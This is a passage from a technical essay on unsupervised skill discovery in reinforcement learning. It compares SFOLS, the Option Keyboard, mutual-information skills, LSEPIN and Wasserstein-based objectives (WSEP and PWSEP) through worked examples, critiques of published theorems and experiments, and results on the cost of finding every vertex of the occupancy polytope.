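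The algorithm that they used to address the vertex discovery problem, SFOLS (successor features optimistic linear support), builds a convex coverage set one policy at a time:

1. It learns an optimal policy for each task that rewards a single feature, and records its successor features.
2. It finds the corner weights, at which the best policy in the current set changes. As a function of the weights, the set's best return is made of flat pieces, and the corner weights are where these pieces meet at a corner.
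3. It estimates how much a new policy could gain at each corner weight, and learns an optimal policy for the most promising one.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no corner weight can yield an improvement.

The algorithm can ignore all weights except the corner weights. Hsien-Te Cheng had already proved that if the set falls short of the optimum anywhere, the largest shortfall occurs at a corner weight.

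Suppose we run SFOLS on the three-room example with features for rooms 1 and 3 only. It first learns policy A for room 1 and policy C for room 3. The two policies tie when room 3 has 2.25 times the weight of room 1, which gives corner weights of 0.31 for room 1 and 0.69 for room 3. No policy does better at those weights, so the algorithm stops. It has found C, which maximizing mutual information does not recover, but not B, because none of the rewards it uses depend on room 2.

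Alegre and colleagues tested SFOLS on Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine on a grid chooses between ten treasures and pays a penalty for each step. The convex coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure. SFOLS needed 13 iterations to learn them all, but after three iterations GPI could reproduce all ten from the three policies learned so far. On a task with a robot arm and four targets, GPI also did much better than selecting a single learned policy until the fifth iteration, when SFOLS had solved the problem.

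### The Option Keyboard

GPI uses the task's weights in every state. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) let a controller change the weights as the agent acts. They compare skills to piano keys and combinations of skills to chords. For example, adding the pseudo-rewards for walking and for grasping an object makes the agent walk while holding the object, and subtracting the one for grasping makes it walk and avoid grasping things. They stress that this differs from switching between skills, because the resulting action can be one that none of the skills would take.

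In their version, the agent keeps the chosen weights until it selects a special action that ends the combination. A later version chooses new weights ω(s) in every state:

π(s) = argmax over a of [max over z of ψ_z(s, a) · ω(s)]

If ω(s) always equals the task's weights, this is the GPI policy, so the best choice of ω does at least as well as GPI. It can do much better, because ω(s) can differ from the task's weights. Suppose the example with one hallway has two features, one for the side room and one for the far room. At the start, the skill's successor features are (9, 0) for entering the side room and (0, 0) for entering the hallway. If the controller chooses the weights (−1, 0), the hallway scores higher, so the agent enters it. In the hallway, the controller can choose (0, 1), and the agent goes on to the far room. The keyboard has then produced two actions in a row that its only skill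 would never take.

The keyboard cannot reliably choose an action if no weights make it score higher than every other action. Suppose the agent makes one decision between four rooms with features (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The last room's features are the average of the other three, so at least one of those rooms scores higher unless the weights are all zero, in which case all four tie. The keyboard therefore cannot reliably solve a task that rewards only the last room. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, give a counterexample of this type and prove that adding more base policies does not help.

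This problem disappears if there is one feature for every state and the successor features are exact. A single skill is then enough to produce an optimal policy for any reward defined on states. For skill z and weights w, the score of an action is

ψ_z(s, a) · w = w(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)

where V is the skill's own value function for the reward w. For any function V we like, there are weights that produce it:

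w(s) = V(s) − γ × (the expected V one step later under z)

If we set V to the optimal value function of the real task, the highest-scoring actions are exactly the optimal ones. The keyboard can therefore recover every missed vertex from any one skill. This works because successor features with one feature per state contain the whole transition rule. But finding the right weights still amounts to solving the task, and a large environment has too many states to give each its own feature.

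### A smaller basis for the keyboard

With few features, it matters which policies the keyboard can use. A convex coverage set would suffice, but its size often grows exponentially with the number of features. The 2025 paper by Alegre and colleagues introduces an algorithm, Option Keyboard Basis (OKB), that looks for a smaller set. It alternates between training the controller and adding policies that the controller needs:

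1. Learn an optimal policy for one task, for example with equal weights on all features.
2. Train the controller ω(s, w), which takes the task's weights as an extra input, on the corner weights of the policies that the keyboard can currently produce.
3. Look for tasks that the keyboard still cannot solve, at the corner weights of both the base policies and the keyboard's policies.
4. If there are any, learn an optimal policy for one of them, add it to the basis, remove policies that have become redundant, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

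Step 3 must detect failure without knowing the optimal policy, so the algorithm checks whether the agent could do better than the trained keyboard by taking a different action once and then following the keyboard again. If it could, the keyboard cannot express the optimal policy. In practice, the program estimates these improvements on stored experience, and step 4 chooses the task with the largest average improvement.

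Alegre and colleagues prove that the final basis is no larger than the convex coverage set, and that with this basis the keyboard is optimal for every linear task with allowed weights. They assume that the agent learns each new base policy perfectly and that training finds an optimal controller whenever one exists. The basis can also solve a task whose reward is not linear in the features if, in every state, some policy in the convex coverage set takes the optimal action. The keyboard can therefore match any controller that switches between policies in the full set, without storing them all.

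In simulations repeated with 15 random seeds, OKB and SFOLS had the same number of interactions per iteration, from 25,000 to 100,000 depending on the environment, but OKB used half of them to train the controller. In Minecart, where a cart mines two ores and tries to save fuel, OKB came close to the best possible return with only two or three base policies. It also did better than SFOLS in a driving simulation with three features. With a robot arm that moves a block towards targets, its lead over SFOLS grew as the number of targets rose from two to eight. OKB's total computing time was similar to or lower than that of the other methods.

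Choosing new tasks at random worked well in Minecart but less well in the driving simulation, so the test in step 3 can matter. With the robot arm, the test's advantage over random choice shrank as the number of features grew. Alegre and colleagues attribute this to the keyboard being able to express more policies from the same basis when there are more features, as in the extreme case with one feature per state.

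Another experiment used a task with a non-linear reward, in which the agent had to collect all five items of one type on a 10-by-10 grid before touching any of the other type. A controller using OKB's basis learned this faster than one using a basis from an earlier method. A standard deep Q-learning agent trained from scratch failed.

### What this means for mutual information skills

These guarantees do not apply to MISL. SFOLS and OKB have access to the reward features during pretraining and use them to look for a task that the current policies cannot solve. If there is one, they train on it next. MISL has neither the features nor a test for unsolved tasks. It keeps the policies that are furthest from their average, whether or not a keyboard could build the remaining vertices from them.

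Features can be learned instead of written by hand. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaces the handcrafted skills of earlier Option Keyboard work with "eigenoptions", which an agent discovers from its own experience without a reward. Chandrasekar and Machado also learn features from reward-free data. Their features are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, which are patterns over the states, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. They train one network to produce a policy for any weighted sum of the first k patterns. If training succeeds, the network produces an optimal policy for any reward that is such a sum, and a controller can switch between policies for other rewards. Smooth rewards need few patterns, but a reward that changes sharply between neighbouring states may need many.

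As with OKB, each of these policies learns to maximise a reward built from the features, whereas MISL skills learn to be distinguishable. But an agent could still learn successor features for MISL skills after pretraining, and then use GPI or a keyboard. In the three-room example, this would recover C from A and B, as long as the agent had tried C often enough to learn where it leads.

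## Is the average of the skills a good start for learning a missed policy?

When neither a single skill nor a combination of skills solves a task, the agent can train further on the new reward. One candidate for the starting policy is the average of the skills, which an agent follows if it draws a skill at random for each episode. This average solves tasks poorly, but Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2021 that the average occupancy of MISL skills is the best starting point against the worst possible reward, if the agent learns in a certain idealised way.

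### The cost of adapting

Suppose the agent starts with occupancy q and then receives a reward r. It moves to a new occupancy u, and pays both for the distance it moves and for any return it still lacks. It chooses u to make the total as small as possible:

cost(q, r) = min over u of [max over w of w · r − u · r + KL(u‖q)]

Both u and w range over the occupancy polytope. The first two terms are the regret that remains after adapting. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the KL term can represent the effort of learning, or can keep the agent from overfitting when it has seen only a few noisy rewards.

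In the three-room example, the average of skills A and B has room probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). (We again leave out the first step, which multiplies every regret and every penalty for moving by γ.) Let the reward be 1 in room 3. If the agent stays at the average, its regret is 0.2. If it moves all the way to C, it has no regret but a penalty of 0.154. The sum of regret and penalty is smallest, at 0.141, when the agent moves about two thirds of the way, where the regret is 0.068 and the penalty is 0.073.

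The theorem considers the worst reward for each start:

min over q of max over r of cost(q, r) = max I(S;Z)

The average occupancy m of the MISL skills is the best start for the worst-case reward. In the three-room example, an agent that starts from m has a total loss of at most 0.310 under any reward, while every other start has a higher loss under some reward. Multiplying the KL term by a constant doesn't change the best start, because the worst-case rewards grow by the same factor.

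Eysenbach and colleagues compare this to meta-learning, where the goal is also a starting point that makes learning fast. Meta-learning methods usually have a set of training tasks and aim for good average performance on similar ones. Here there are no training tasks, and the guarantee covers the worst case.

### Proof

The published proof first lets u be any distribution over states, including ones that no policy can achieve. Under that simplification, the proof has three steps:

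1. Fix q and r. The best adapted occupancy multiplies the starting share of each state by e to the power of its reward, and rescales the result to sum to 1: u*(s) = q(s) e^r(s) / N, where N = Σ q(s) e^r(s). This is the minimum because KL(u‖q) − u · r = KL(u‖u*) − log N, and a KL divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal. The cost is therefore max over w of w · r − log N.
2. Now fix a target w and look for the worst reward. Expanding the logarithms gives w · r − log N = KL(w‖q) − KL(w‖u*). The right side is largest when u* = w, which happens when r(s) = log(w(s)/q(s)), plus any constant. The cost is then KL(w‖q).
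3. The worst case for a start q is therefore the largest KL(w‖q) over all achievable w. The start that minimises it is the centre of the smallest KL ball around the polytope, which is m, and the ball's radius is the maximum mutual information.

The worst reward in step 2 is high in states that the target visits more often than the start does. For target C and start m, it is 1.10 in room 3 and −0.25 in the other two rooms. If the target never visits some state, the worst reward there is minus infinity, so finite rewards can get arbitrarily close to the maximum cost but can't reach it.

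The simplification in step 1 can give absurd results for some rewards. With a reward of 5 in room 3, u* would put the agent there with probability 0.94, although no policy can exceed 0.3. The formula then gives a cost of −1.256, because u* has a higher expected reward than the best real policy. The true cost is 0.154, since the agent's best choice is to move all the way to C.

The theorem still holds if we require u to be achievable, for two reasons:

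- Removing options can only raise a minimum, so the true cost of each reward is at least the simplified one. The worst true cost is therefore at least max KL(w‖q).
- For any reward, the agent can move to an optimal occupancy w, which is achievable by definition. It then has no regret and pays KL(w‖q), so no reward costs more than max KL(w‖q).

The two bounds are equal, so the true and simplified problems have the same worst case for every start q, and therefore the same best start.

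### How far away are the missed vertices?

Maximising mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also makes their average a good starting point. The average is the centre of the smallest ball around the polytope, and the skills lie on the ball's surface, so a missed vertex is never further from the average than the skills are. In the three-room example, C is 0.154 nats from the average, compared with 0.310 for A and B.

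Starting from a skill can be much worse. The divergence of C from skill A is

0.35 log(0.35/0.8) + 0.35 log(0.35/0.1) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = 0.479

and the divergence from B is the same. In the ten corridors, where one skill always goes left and the other always goes right, the difference is extreme. Every other policy enters some rooms that the first skill never visits and some that the second never visits, so it is infinitely far from both. It is only log 2 ≈ 0.693 from their average.

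But a learned skill can be a better start than the average for learning a missed policy. Suppose the three-room agent has a fourth action, D, which leads to the rooms with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. D is a vertex, but MISL still learns only A and B because D's divergence from the average is 0.298. D's divergence from A is 0.045, so an agent that needs D should start from A.

The theorem compares only starts that the agent fixes before it sees the reward. An agent that keeps all its skills can try each of them on the new task and start from the best one. In the original three-room example, A or B is already optimal for 85.4% of isotropic rewards. Averaged over all isotropic rewards, the distance to the optimal occupancy is 0.070 from the nearest skill and 0.287 from the average of the skills. The average of the skills is the better start only in the worst case, where its distance is 0.310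 and the nearest skill's is 0.479.

### The update is idealised

Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the adaptation in their theorem amounts to one step of natural gradient descent on the occupancy itself. A natural gradient method measures a step by how much it changes a distribution, here the distribution over states. As in the proof, the step multiplies each state's share by e^r(s).

A real agent can change its occupancy only indirectly, by changing the weights of a network. This changes its action probabilities and therefore the states it visits. Carrying out the idealised step requires knowing how each change in the weights affects all later states, and finding that out would probably require exploring the environment. Eysenbach and colleagues call this idealised method a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm, and suggest designing skill discovery for more realistic ones.

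In the three-room example, C's state occupancy is close to the average of A's and B's, but a policy with that average occupancy chooses A half the time and B the other half, and never chooses C. An ordinary policy gradient raises the score of an action in proportion to how often the agent takes it, so an agent that never takes C never learns to. If the agent takes C once in 1,000 attempts, its score for C initially rises about a tenth as fast as if it took C once in 100. Starting from skill A has the same problem. This kind of learner depends on how often the starting policy tries C, which state occupancies don't show.

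The opposite problem arises in the ten corridors, where the divergence from "always left" to a policy that turns right in one corridor is infinite, even though the agent has to change only one decision.

*Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses methods that are closer to the idealised update because they measure a step by the change in state-action occupancy. It proves that they converge, and that the error shrinks exponentially for some standard types of policy, including tables of action scores. These results concern how fast the agent learns and do not identify the best start.

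Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested a related start in a grid world. For each square, they found the action probabilities that maximise the mutual information between the agent's action and the next square, and pretrained a policy to use them. They then trained it further with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, separately for every possible goal. The pretrained policy needed less data than an untrained one. A policy pretrained to seek out squares from which it could reach many others needed even less.

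Schneider and colleagues link their first policy to the optimal starting point in the 2021 theorem, but the two match only loosely. Their policy maximises information one action at a time, while the theorem's starting point is an average of whole skills. They also report average performance over goals, so the experiment doesn't test the worst case.

### Starting from the nearest skill

In practice, most methods start further training from one skill, as in the DIAYN experiments. Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) copied the best skill's policy network and also the network that estimates future reward, which had learned to predict the pseudo-reward. Copying the second network sped up learning further because the best skill's pseudo-reward was close to the task's reward. *ComSD* (2023), which presents another skill discovery method, notes that earlier work chose the starting skill at random, by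 its reward or in advance. It uses a skill chosen in advance, and points out that testing only one skill does not adequately measure the diversity of the set.

Yang and colleagues therefore object that a theorem about starting from the average gives little insight into why these methods work. They propose the worst-case adaptation cost, which assumes that the agent starts from the skill nearest to the optimal occupancy:

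WAC = max over w of min over z of KL(ρ_z‖w)

Here w ranges over the occupancies that are optimal for some task. If the skills cover every vertex, the worst-case adaptation cost is zero. In the three-room example, C is the only missed vertex, and the cost is KL(A‖C) = 0.426.

This number is not directly comparable with the costs in the 2021 theorem, because the theorem uses the KL divergence of the target from the start, which is 0.479 for C and A, while Yang and colleagues use the divergence of the start from the target. In their direction, the average is 0.116 from C, so C is closer to the average than to either skill in both directions.

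In the theorem's direction, the penalty is infinite if the target visits a state that the start never visits, which is roughly when an agent has to explore. In the direction used by Yang and colleagues, the penalty is infinite if the start visits a state that the target never visits. It is less clear why that should make learning hard, since the agent only has to stop visiting that state.

### LSEPIN

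Several sets of skills can have the same maximal mutual information, and some of them may be better starting points than others. To choose between them, Yang and colleagues measure how easily an observer can recognise each skill separately. Let 1_z be 1 if the agent is running skill z and 0 if it is running any other. The mutual information between this yes-or-no variable and the visited state is

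I(S;1_z) = p(z) KL(ρ_z‖m) + (1 − p(z)) KL(ρ_other‖m)

where ρ_other is the average occupancy of the other skills. LSEPIN (least separability and informativeness) is the smallest of these values over all skills. A set scores badly if even one skill is hard to tell apart from the rest.

Their main theorem about LSEPIN compares sets that all maximise mutual information, have at most |S| skills each and share some skill z. It concerns the tasks for which z is the furthest skill from the optimal occupancy w. The argument has three steps:

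1. The average divergence from the skills to w, weighted by p(z), is I(S;Z) + KL(m‖w). All optimal sets have the same I(S;Z) and the same m, so this average, K, is the same for each of them.
2. Let D be the divergence from z to w. Taking z out of the average shows that the nearest of the other skills has a divergence of at most (K − p(z) D)/(1 − p(z)). Because z is the furthest skill, D is at least K, and this limit falls as p(z) rises.
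3. Among these sets, a higher I(S;1_z) implies a higher p(z), and therefore a lower limit.

The earlier environment with six actions shows the theorem at work. Three evenly spread skills maximise mutual information there:

(0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6)

We can also replace the last skill with (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which is closer to the second skill, and use probabilities of about 0.467, 0.111 and 0.422. In both the original set and the new one, the skill furthest from the missed vertex (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) is (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). The limit for this vertex rises from 0.214 in the original set to 0.384 in the new one, but the actual divergence from the nearest skill rises only from 0.208 to 0.220.

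| Skills learned | Mutual information | LSEPIN | Worst-case adaptation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, evenly spread | 0.201 | 0.100 | 0.208 |
| Three, two of them close together | 0.201 | 0.025 | 0.220 |
| All six | 0.201 | 0.040 | 0 |

Between the two sets of three, LSEPIN picks the better one. But it also ranks the evenly spread set above the set of all six, which solves every task without further training. With more skills, each one runs less often and reveals less about the state, so LSEPIN tends to fall even if the new skills are useful. (The theorem doesn't cover the set of six, since the environment has only four states.)

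The theorem also guarantees only that an upper limit on the cost falls, and the cost itself need not fall. Yang and colleagues extend it from a single skill to LSEPIN and the worst-case cost by assuming that all optimal occupancies are equally far from the average and that each skill matters equally. They argue that this is reasonable when the state space is large and the optimal occupancies are far from the average. The equal-distance assumption fails in the three-room example, where the divergence from the average is 0.418 to A and only 0.116 to C.

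LSEPIN does not help the three-room agent find C either. With three equally likely codes, a set with two copies of A and one of B has an LSEPIN of 0.073, while a set with A, B and C has only 0.030. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that adding LSEPIN to mutual information cannot recover vertices inside the ball, and they propose other objectives, WSEP and PWSEP, to do so.

### Experiments with LSEPIN

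Yang and colleagues train agents using two estimates of LSEPIN, one from a network that predicts whether a state came from a given skill and one from distances between sampled states. They added each estimate to a MISL method with an exploration bonus and tested the results in a continuous maze. LSEPIN rose from 161.5 to 244.6 with the network and to 243.4 with the distances. (These values are sums over samples, so only the comparison matters.) The mutual information also rose, and in the plotted paths the skills trained with the network overlapped less. The maze experiment shows that an agent can optimise LSEPIN, but it did not test whether the skills were better starting points for new tasks.

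They looked at later tasks with a simulated four-legged ant that had to walk to set positions:

| Agent | LSEPIN | Mutual information | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.1 | 20.8 | −0.95 |
| MISL with LSEPIN | 20.1 | 127.6 | −0.46 |
| DADS, an earlier MISL method | 31.0 | 248.5 | −0.37 |

Yang and colleagues found that the correlation with task performance was 0.95 for LSEPIN and 0.92 for mutual information. When they measured only the ant's horizontal position, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.83. This is weak evidence for the theory they use it to support. There are only three agents, and one of them is untrained. With three data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The agents also rank in the same order on both measures, and the best agent, DADS, was not trained on LSEPIN and benefited from prior knowledge and special tuning.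 The comparison includes no ant trained with the same MISL method but without LSEPIN, so it cannot show whether adding LSEPIN improved performance.

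## Can a different objective find every optimal policy?

MISL misses vertices that lie too close to the average of its skills. Yang and colleagues therefore propose objectives that compare the skills with each other. They replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance and prove that one of their algorithms, PWSEP, finds every vertex.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance is the least work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another, if we think of probability as sand that we have to carry between states. We first choose a ground distance d(s, s′) between every two states. A transport plan T(s, s′) then specifies how much probability to carry from s to s′, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

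W(p, q) = min over T of Σ T(s, s′) d(s, s′)

The plan must take p(s) out of each state s and deliver q(s′) to each state s′.

In the three-room example, suppose each pair of rooms is 1 apart. (We again leave out the first step, which only multiplies each distance by γ.) Action A has room probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and B has (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so turning A into B means moving 0.7 of the probability from room 1 to room 2, which makes the distance between them 0.7. Turning A into C, which has (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), means moving 0.25 from room 1 to room 2 and 0.2 from room 1 to room 3, for a distance of 0.45. By symmetry, B is also 0.45 from C.

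Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance is a metric. It is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from A to B is 0.7 directly and 0.9 through C. It also stays finite when two skills share no states. In the ten-metre corridor from earlier, ten skills that stop a centimetre apart have the same mutual information as ten that stop a metre apart, but the Wasserstein distances between the closer skills are a hundred times smaller.

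A second formula gives the same number:

W(p, q) = max over r of (p · r − q · r)

where r ranges over rewards that change by at most 1 per unit of ground distance. The Wasserstein distance between two skills is therefore the largest difference in return that any such smooth reward can produce. For A and C, a reward of 1 in rooms 2 and 3 gives 0.2 and 0.65, a difference of 0.45. Ji and colleagues conclude from their counterexamples that a scalable objective has to align the geometry of information with that of rewards. The Wasserstein distance does this for smooth rewards, provided that the ground distance suits the tasks.

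### Changing the distance but keeping the average

The simplest change is to use the new distance in the old formula, maximising the average of W(ρ_z, m), where m is still the average occupancy. Yang and colleagues point out that this objective has the same limitation as MISL because it still favours the vertices furthest from the average.

In the three-room example, A and B are each 0.35 from their average, and C is 0.2 from it. Using A and B equally often gives a score of 0.35. Giving C a probability of 0.1 lowers the score to 0.342, so maximizing the objective still leaves C out.

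Yang and colleagues treat this as the same smallest-ball problem as before, but the two problems are not exactly equivalent. Shifting the average slightly barely changes the skills' average KL divergence from it, but can noticeably change their average Wasserstein distance from it. If C reached room 3 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3, the best solution would give C a probability of about 3%, even though C would be 0.24 from the average and the other two skills would be 0.35 from it. So the skills need not all be equally far from the average, but a vertex close to it can still be left out of the solution.

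### WSEP

WSEP (Wasserstein separability) drops the average and adds up the distances between skills:

WSEP = Σ W(ρ_i, ρ_j) over all ordered pairs of different skills

Each pair counts twice. There is no centre, so skills no longer have to be equally far from one.

When all skills but one are fixed, the sum of distances from that skill to the others is a convex function of its occupancy. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex, so some best set of skills always consists of vertices. Yang and colleagues state that every skill must be at a vertex, but that requires strict convexity. With rooms at unit distance, the Wasserstein distance is convex but not strictly convex, so ties can occur. Suppose three actions lead with certainty to three different rooms. The skill that enters room 1 is then at distance 1 from the skill for room 2, the skill for room 3, and every mixture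 of those two. Other best sets may therefore include skills that are not at vertices.

The triangle inequality explains how WSEP can find C. Suppose an agent has skills A and B and adds a third. A second copy of A adds W(A, B), while C adds W(A, C) + W(B, C), which can't be smaller. In the three-room example, A, B, C scores 3.2 and A, B, A scores 2.8. In the example by Yang and colleagues with three states and three actions, all three vertices score 2.8, while two vertices with one duplicated score 2.4. The argument fails if we add up KL divergences instead. In the three-room example, A, B, A would then score 5.82 and A, B, C only 4.72, so the agent would duplicate A.

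With more skills, however, WSEP can lose C again:

| Number of skills | Best score with A and B only | Best score with C included |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

An agent with four skills does best with two copies of A and two of B.

Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with four vertices. The fourth vertex almost coincides with the second, and the first is much further from the rest. Once the agent has skills at the first three vertices, a fourth skill next to the first vertex adds more distance than one at the fourth vertex, so the agent learns a near or exact duplicate of its first skill and misses the fourth vertex.

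WSEP can find fewer vertices than MISL. Suppose there are three rooms in a row, with neighbouring rooms 1 apart, and each of three actions always leads to a different room. MISL learns to reach all three rooms, because the room then identifies the skill. With four skills, sending two to each end room scores 16 under WSEP, while any set of skills that includes the middle room scores at most 14.

Nor does a higher WSEP always make further training easier. Yang and colleagues define the mean adaptation cost as the average distance from each missed vertex to the nearest skill. Their proof shows that for K distinct skills and M missed vertices,

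mean adaptation cost ≤ (L − WSEP) / (K M)

where L is the total distance from the skills to all vertices. (Their theorem as printed multiplies WSEP by K − 1, which the proof doesn't support. With four rooms at unit distance and three skills, the printed limit would be −1, although the cost is 1.) Changing the skills also changes L, so a set with a higher WSEP may have a higher cost. In a row of five rooms, skills at the two ends have a WSEP of 8 and a mean adaptation cost of 1.33. Skills for the second and fourth rooms have a WSEP of only 4, but their cost is 1.

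### PWSEP

PWSEP (projected WSEP) learns one skill at a time. In each round, it looks for the policy whose occupancy is furthest from every mixture of the skills it already has:

maximise over ρ: min over λ of W(ρ, Σ λ_j ρ_j)

The weights λ_j are non-negative and sum to 1, so the inner minimum is the distance from ρ to the convex hull of the earlier skills. The first round has no earlier skills, so it uses the distance from a random policy instead. The algorithm stops when the largest distance is zero.

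The theorem states that PWSEP finds all the vertices in as many rounds as there are vertices. Its proof rests on three facts:

1. The distance from a point to a convex set is a convex function of the point, so some vertex attains the maximum.
2. A vertex that the agent has already found is at distance zero. A vertex that it has not found is at a positive distance, because a corner of the polytope is never a mixture of other points in it.
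3. As long as a vertex is missing, the maximum is therefore positive and the next skill is new. Once none is missing, the hull is the whole polytope and the distance is zero.

In the three-room example, suppose the first skill is A. PWSEP adds B next because B is 0.7 from A, while C is only 0.45 from A. Every mixture of A and B reaches room 3 with probability 0.1, so turning one into C requires moving at least 0.2 of probability into that room. For an even mixture, moving exactly 0.2 is enough, so C is 0.2 from the hull of A and B, and PWSEP adds it in the third round. The fourth search finds a distance of zero.

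Ties can make the search stop at a mixture of skills instead of a vertex. Suppose three actions lead with certainty to three rooms, each at distance 1 from the others, and the first skill enters room 1. Every mixture of the other two actions is equally far from the first skill, so the search may stop at any of them. Yang and colleagues suggest adding that mixture to the set temporarily and continuing the search from there. If the mixture is split evenly between rooms 2 and 3, the skill for room 2 is 0.5 from the enlarged hull, so the search moves on to a vertex. They describe such ties as extreme cases, but symmetric environments produce them easily.

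An agent that stops early also gets a guarantee. If every policy is within ε of the hull, then for any reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of ground distance, some mixture of skills has a return within ε of the best possible, and so does the best single skill. With only A and B, γ = 0.9 and the first step included, ε is 0.18, which equals the regret for a reward of 1 in room 3.

### PWSEP and WSEP in a maze

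Yang and colleagues train agents on WSEP using a network that learns a smooth function separating the states of different skills, and they reward each skill according to that function. This method is based on the second formula for the Wasserstein distance. For PWSEP, they give every skill its own network and find the mixture weights with CMA-ES, a search method that needs no gradients.

They compared the methods in a continuous maze:

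| Training method | Mutual information | WSEP |
|---|---|---|
| MISL with an exploration bonus | 787.9 | 15.3 |
| The same with LSEPIN, estimated by a network | 1060.6 | 23.5 |
| The same with LSEPIN, estimated from distances | 965.6 | 29.3 |
| WSEP | 1090.0 | 30.9 |
| PWSEP | 942.3 | 31.6 |

The WSEP agent has a higher estimated mutual information than the agent trained to maximise mutual information. The estimate uses distances between sampled states, so, as Yang and colleagues note, it partly measures the same thing as WSEP. Both Wasserstein methods spread skills out in a maze, but the results don't show how many vertices either method found, and the maze had no later tasks. In the simulated ant experiment, WSEP correlated with task performance at 0.93, but none of the three agents was trained on WSEP or PWSEP.

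The last PWSEP skill moved away from the other skills instead of entering an unexplored branch of the maze. Yang and colleagues suggest that it was stuck in a local optimum.

### The cost of finding every vertex

Yang and colleagues say that PWSEP can discover every policy that could be the best starting point for a later task, and that it solves the vertex discovery problem. The geometry supports this claim for an ideal learner. But an exact method already existed in principle, since one could list all deterministic policies and keep those at vertices. The problem posed in the 2021 analysis was to find a tractable method.

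PWSEP reduces the number of policies the agent has to learn, from 81 to three in the three-room example. Yang and colleagues also argue that it can need fewer policies than SFOLS, which may learn some on edges or faces. But PWSEP still needs one round per vertex, which means 1,024 rounds for the ten corridors and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the polytope of state-action occupancies has the structure of a product of simplices, one for each state, so it has |A|^|S| vertices if every policy visits every state. When rewards depend on actions, the number of vertices is therefore normally exponential in the number of states.

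Each round is also harder than an ordinary reinforcement learning task. In an ordinary task the return is linear in the occupancy, so every local optimum is a global one. Here the agent maximises the distance to a hull, a convex function that can have local peaks. A local peak at a positive distance is still useful, because it gives a new vertex once the agent has resolved any ties. It is hard to know when to stop, because the distance is zero everywhere inside the hull. Small changes to a policy there give no signal, so an agent that finds nothing new cannot tell whether it has finished or is stuck.

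If the transition rule is known, a local search can replace the global one. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) look for all policies that no other policy beats on every score in tasks with several scores. They prove that neighbouring vertices on this front almost always differ by one action in one state. Their algorithm solves one task to find a first vertex, then repeatedly checks the policies that differ from a known vertex in a single state. With four actions and ten states, there are only 30 such policies per step, although the algorithm must also compute the faces around each vertex.

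If each state's occupancy is a separate score, all vertices lie on the front, because occupancies sum to 1, so a policy can spend more time in one state only by spending less in another. But the theorem holds only for almost all rewards and transition rules, and these scores could be among the exceptions. It also assumes that the agent can start in any state. The number of steps still equals the number of vertices.

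Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) prove in *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all the vertices of a general polyhedron in time proportional to some power of their number. In *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron*, Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2008) extend this result to polyhedra whose vertices have only zeros and ones as coordinates, and note that a polynomial method exists for bounded polytopes of the same kind. Occupancy polytopes are bounded, so neither hardness proof applies to them directly.

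Another drawback is that someone has to choose the ground distance. If room 3 were 10 away from the other two rooms, C would be 2.25 from both A and B, and an agent with two skills would learn C and either A or B. A complete run of PWSEP finds the same vertices under any true metric on the states, but if the run stops early, the vertices it has found depend on the choice. Yang and colleagues suggest physical distance for robots and Manhattan distance for grids, and acknowledge that the choice may require strong prior knowledge. They hope to learn a representation in which ordinary distance reflects how hard it is to travel between states. METRA takes a similar approach. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) instead estimates how often skills visit each region, rewards a skill for leaving the regions that others have explored, and supports this objective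 with experiments.

### Covering the policies approximately

An agent can avoid the exponential list if it accepts a small loss. Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022), in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, look for a finite set of policies such that every other policy is close to one of them. They measure closeness by

D₂(x‖y) = Σ x(s, a)² / y(s, a)

where x is the state-action occupancy of the policy to be covered and y that of its representative. D₂ is 1 when the two are equal and infinite if the representative never takes an action that the other policy takes. A set is a valid compression if every policy has a representative with D₂ of at most σ.

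Finding the smallest such set is a set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Mutti and colleagues turn it into a game in which one player places K policies and the other looks for a policy that they cover badly. The first player then adjusts the nearest of its K policies, and the process repeats. Checking the final cover exactly is also NP-hard, so the algorithm solves a linear program to get an upper bound on the worst D₂. If the bound exceeds σ, the algorithm starts again with K + 1 policies.

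For rewards between −R and R, their theorem bounds the normalised loss from using the best representative by R√(log σ). The constant in this bound is slightly too small. Suppose a policy always goes left, and its only representative goes left or right with equal probability, so D₂ is 2. If the reward is R for everything on the left and −R for everything on the right, the loss is R, but the theorem's bound with σ = 2 is only 0.83R. A standard inequality between KL divergence and differences in probability gives a bound of R√(2 log σ), which holds.

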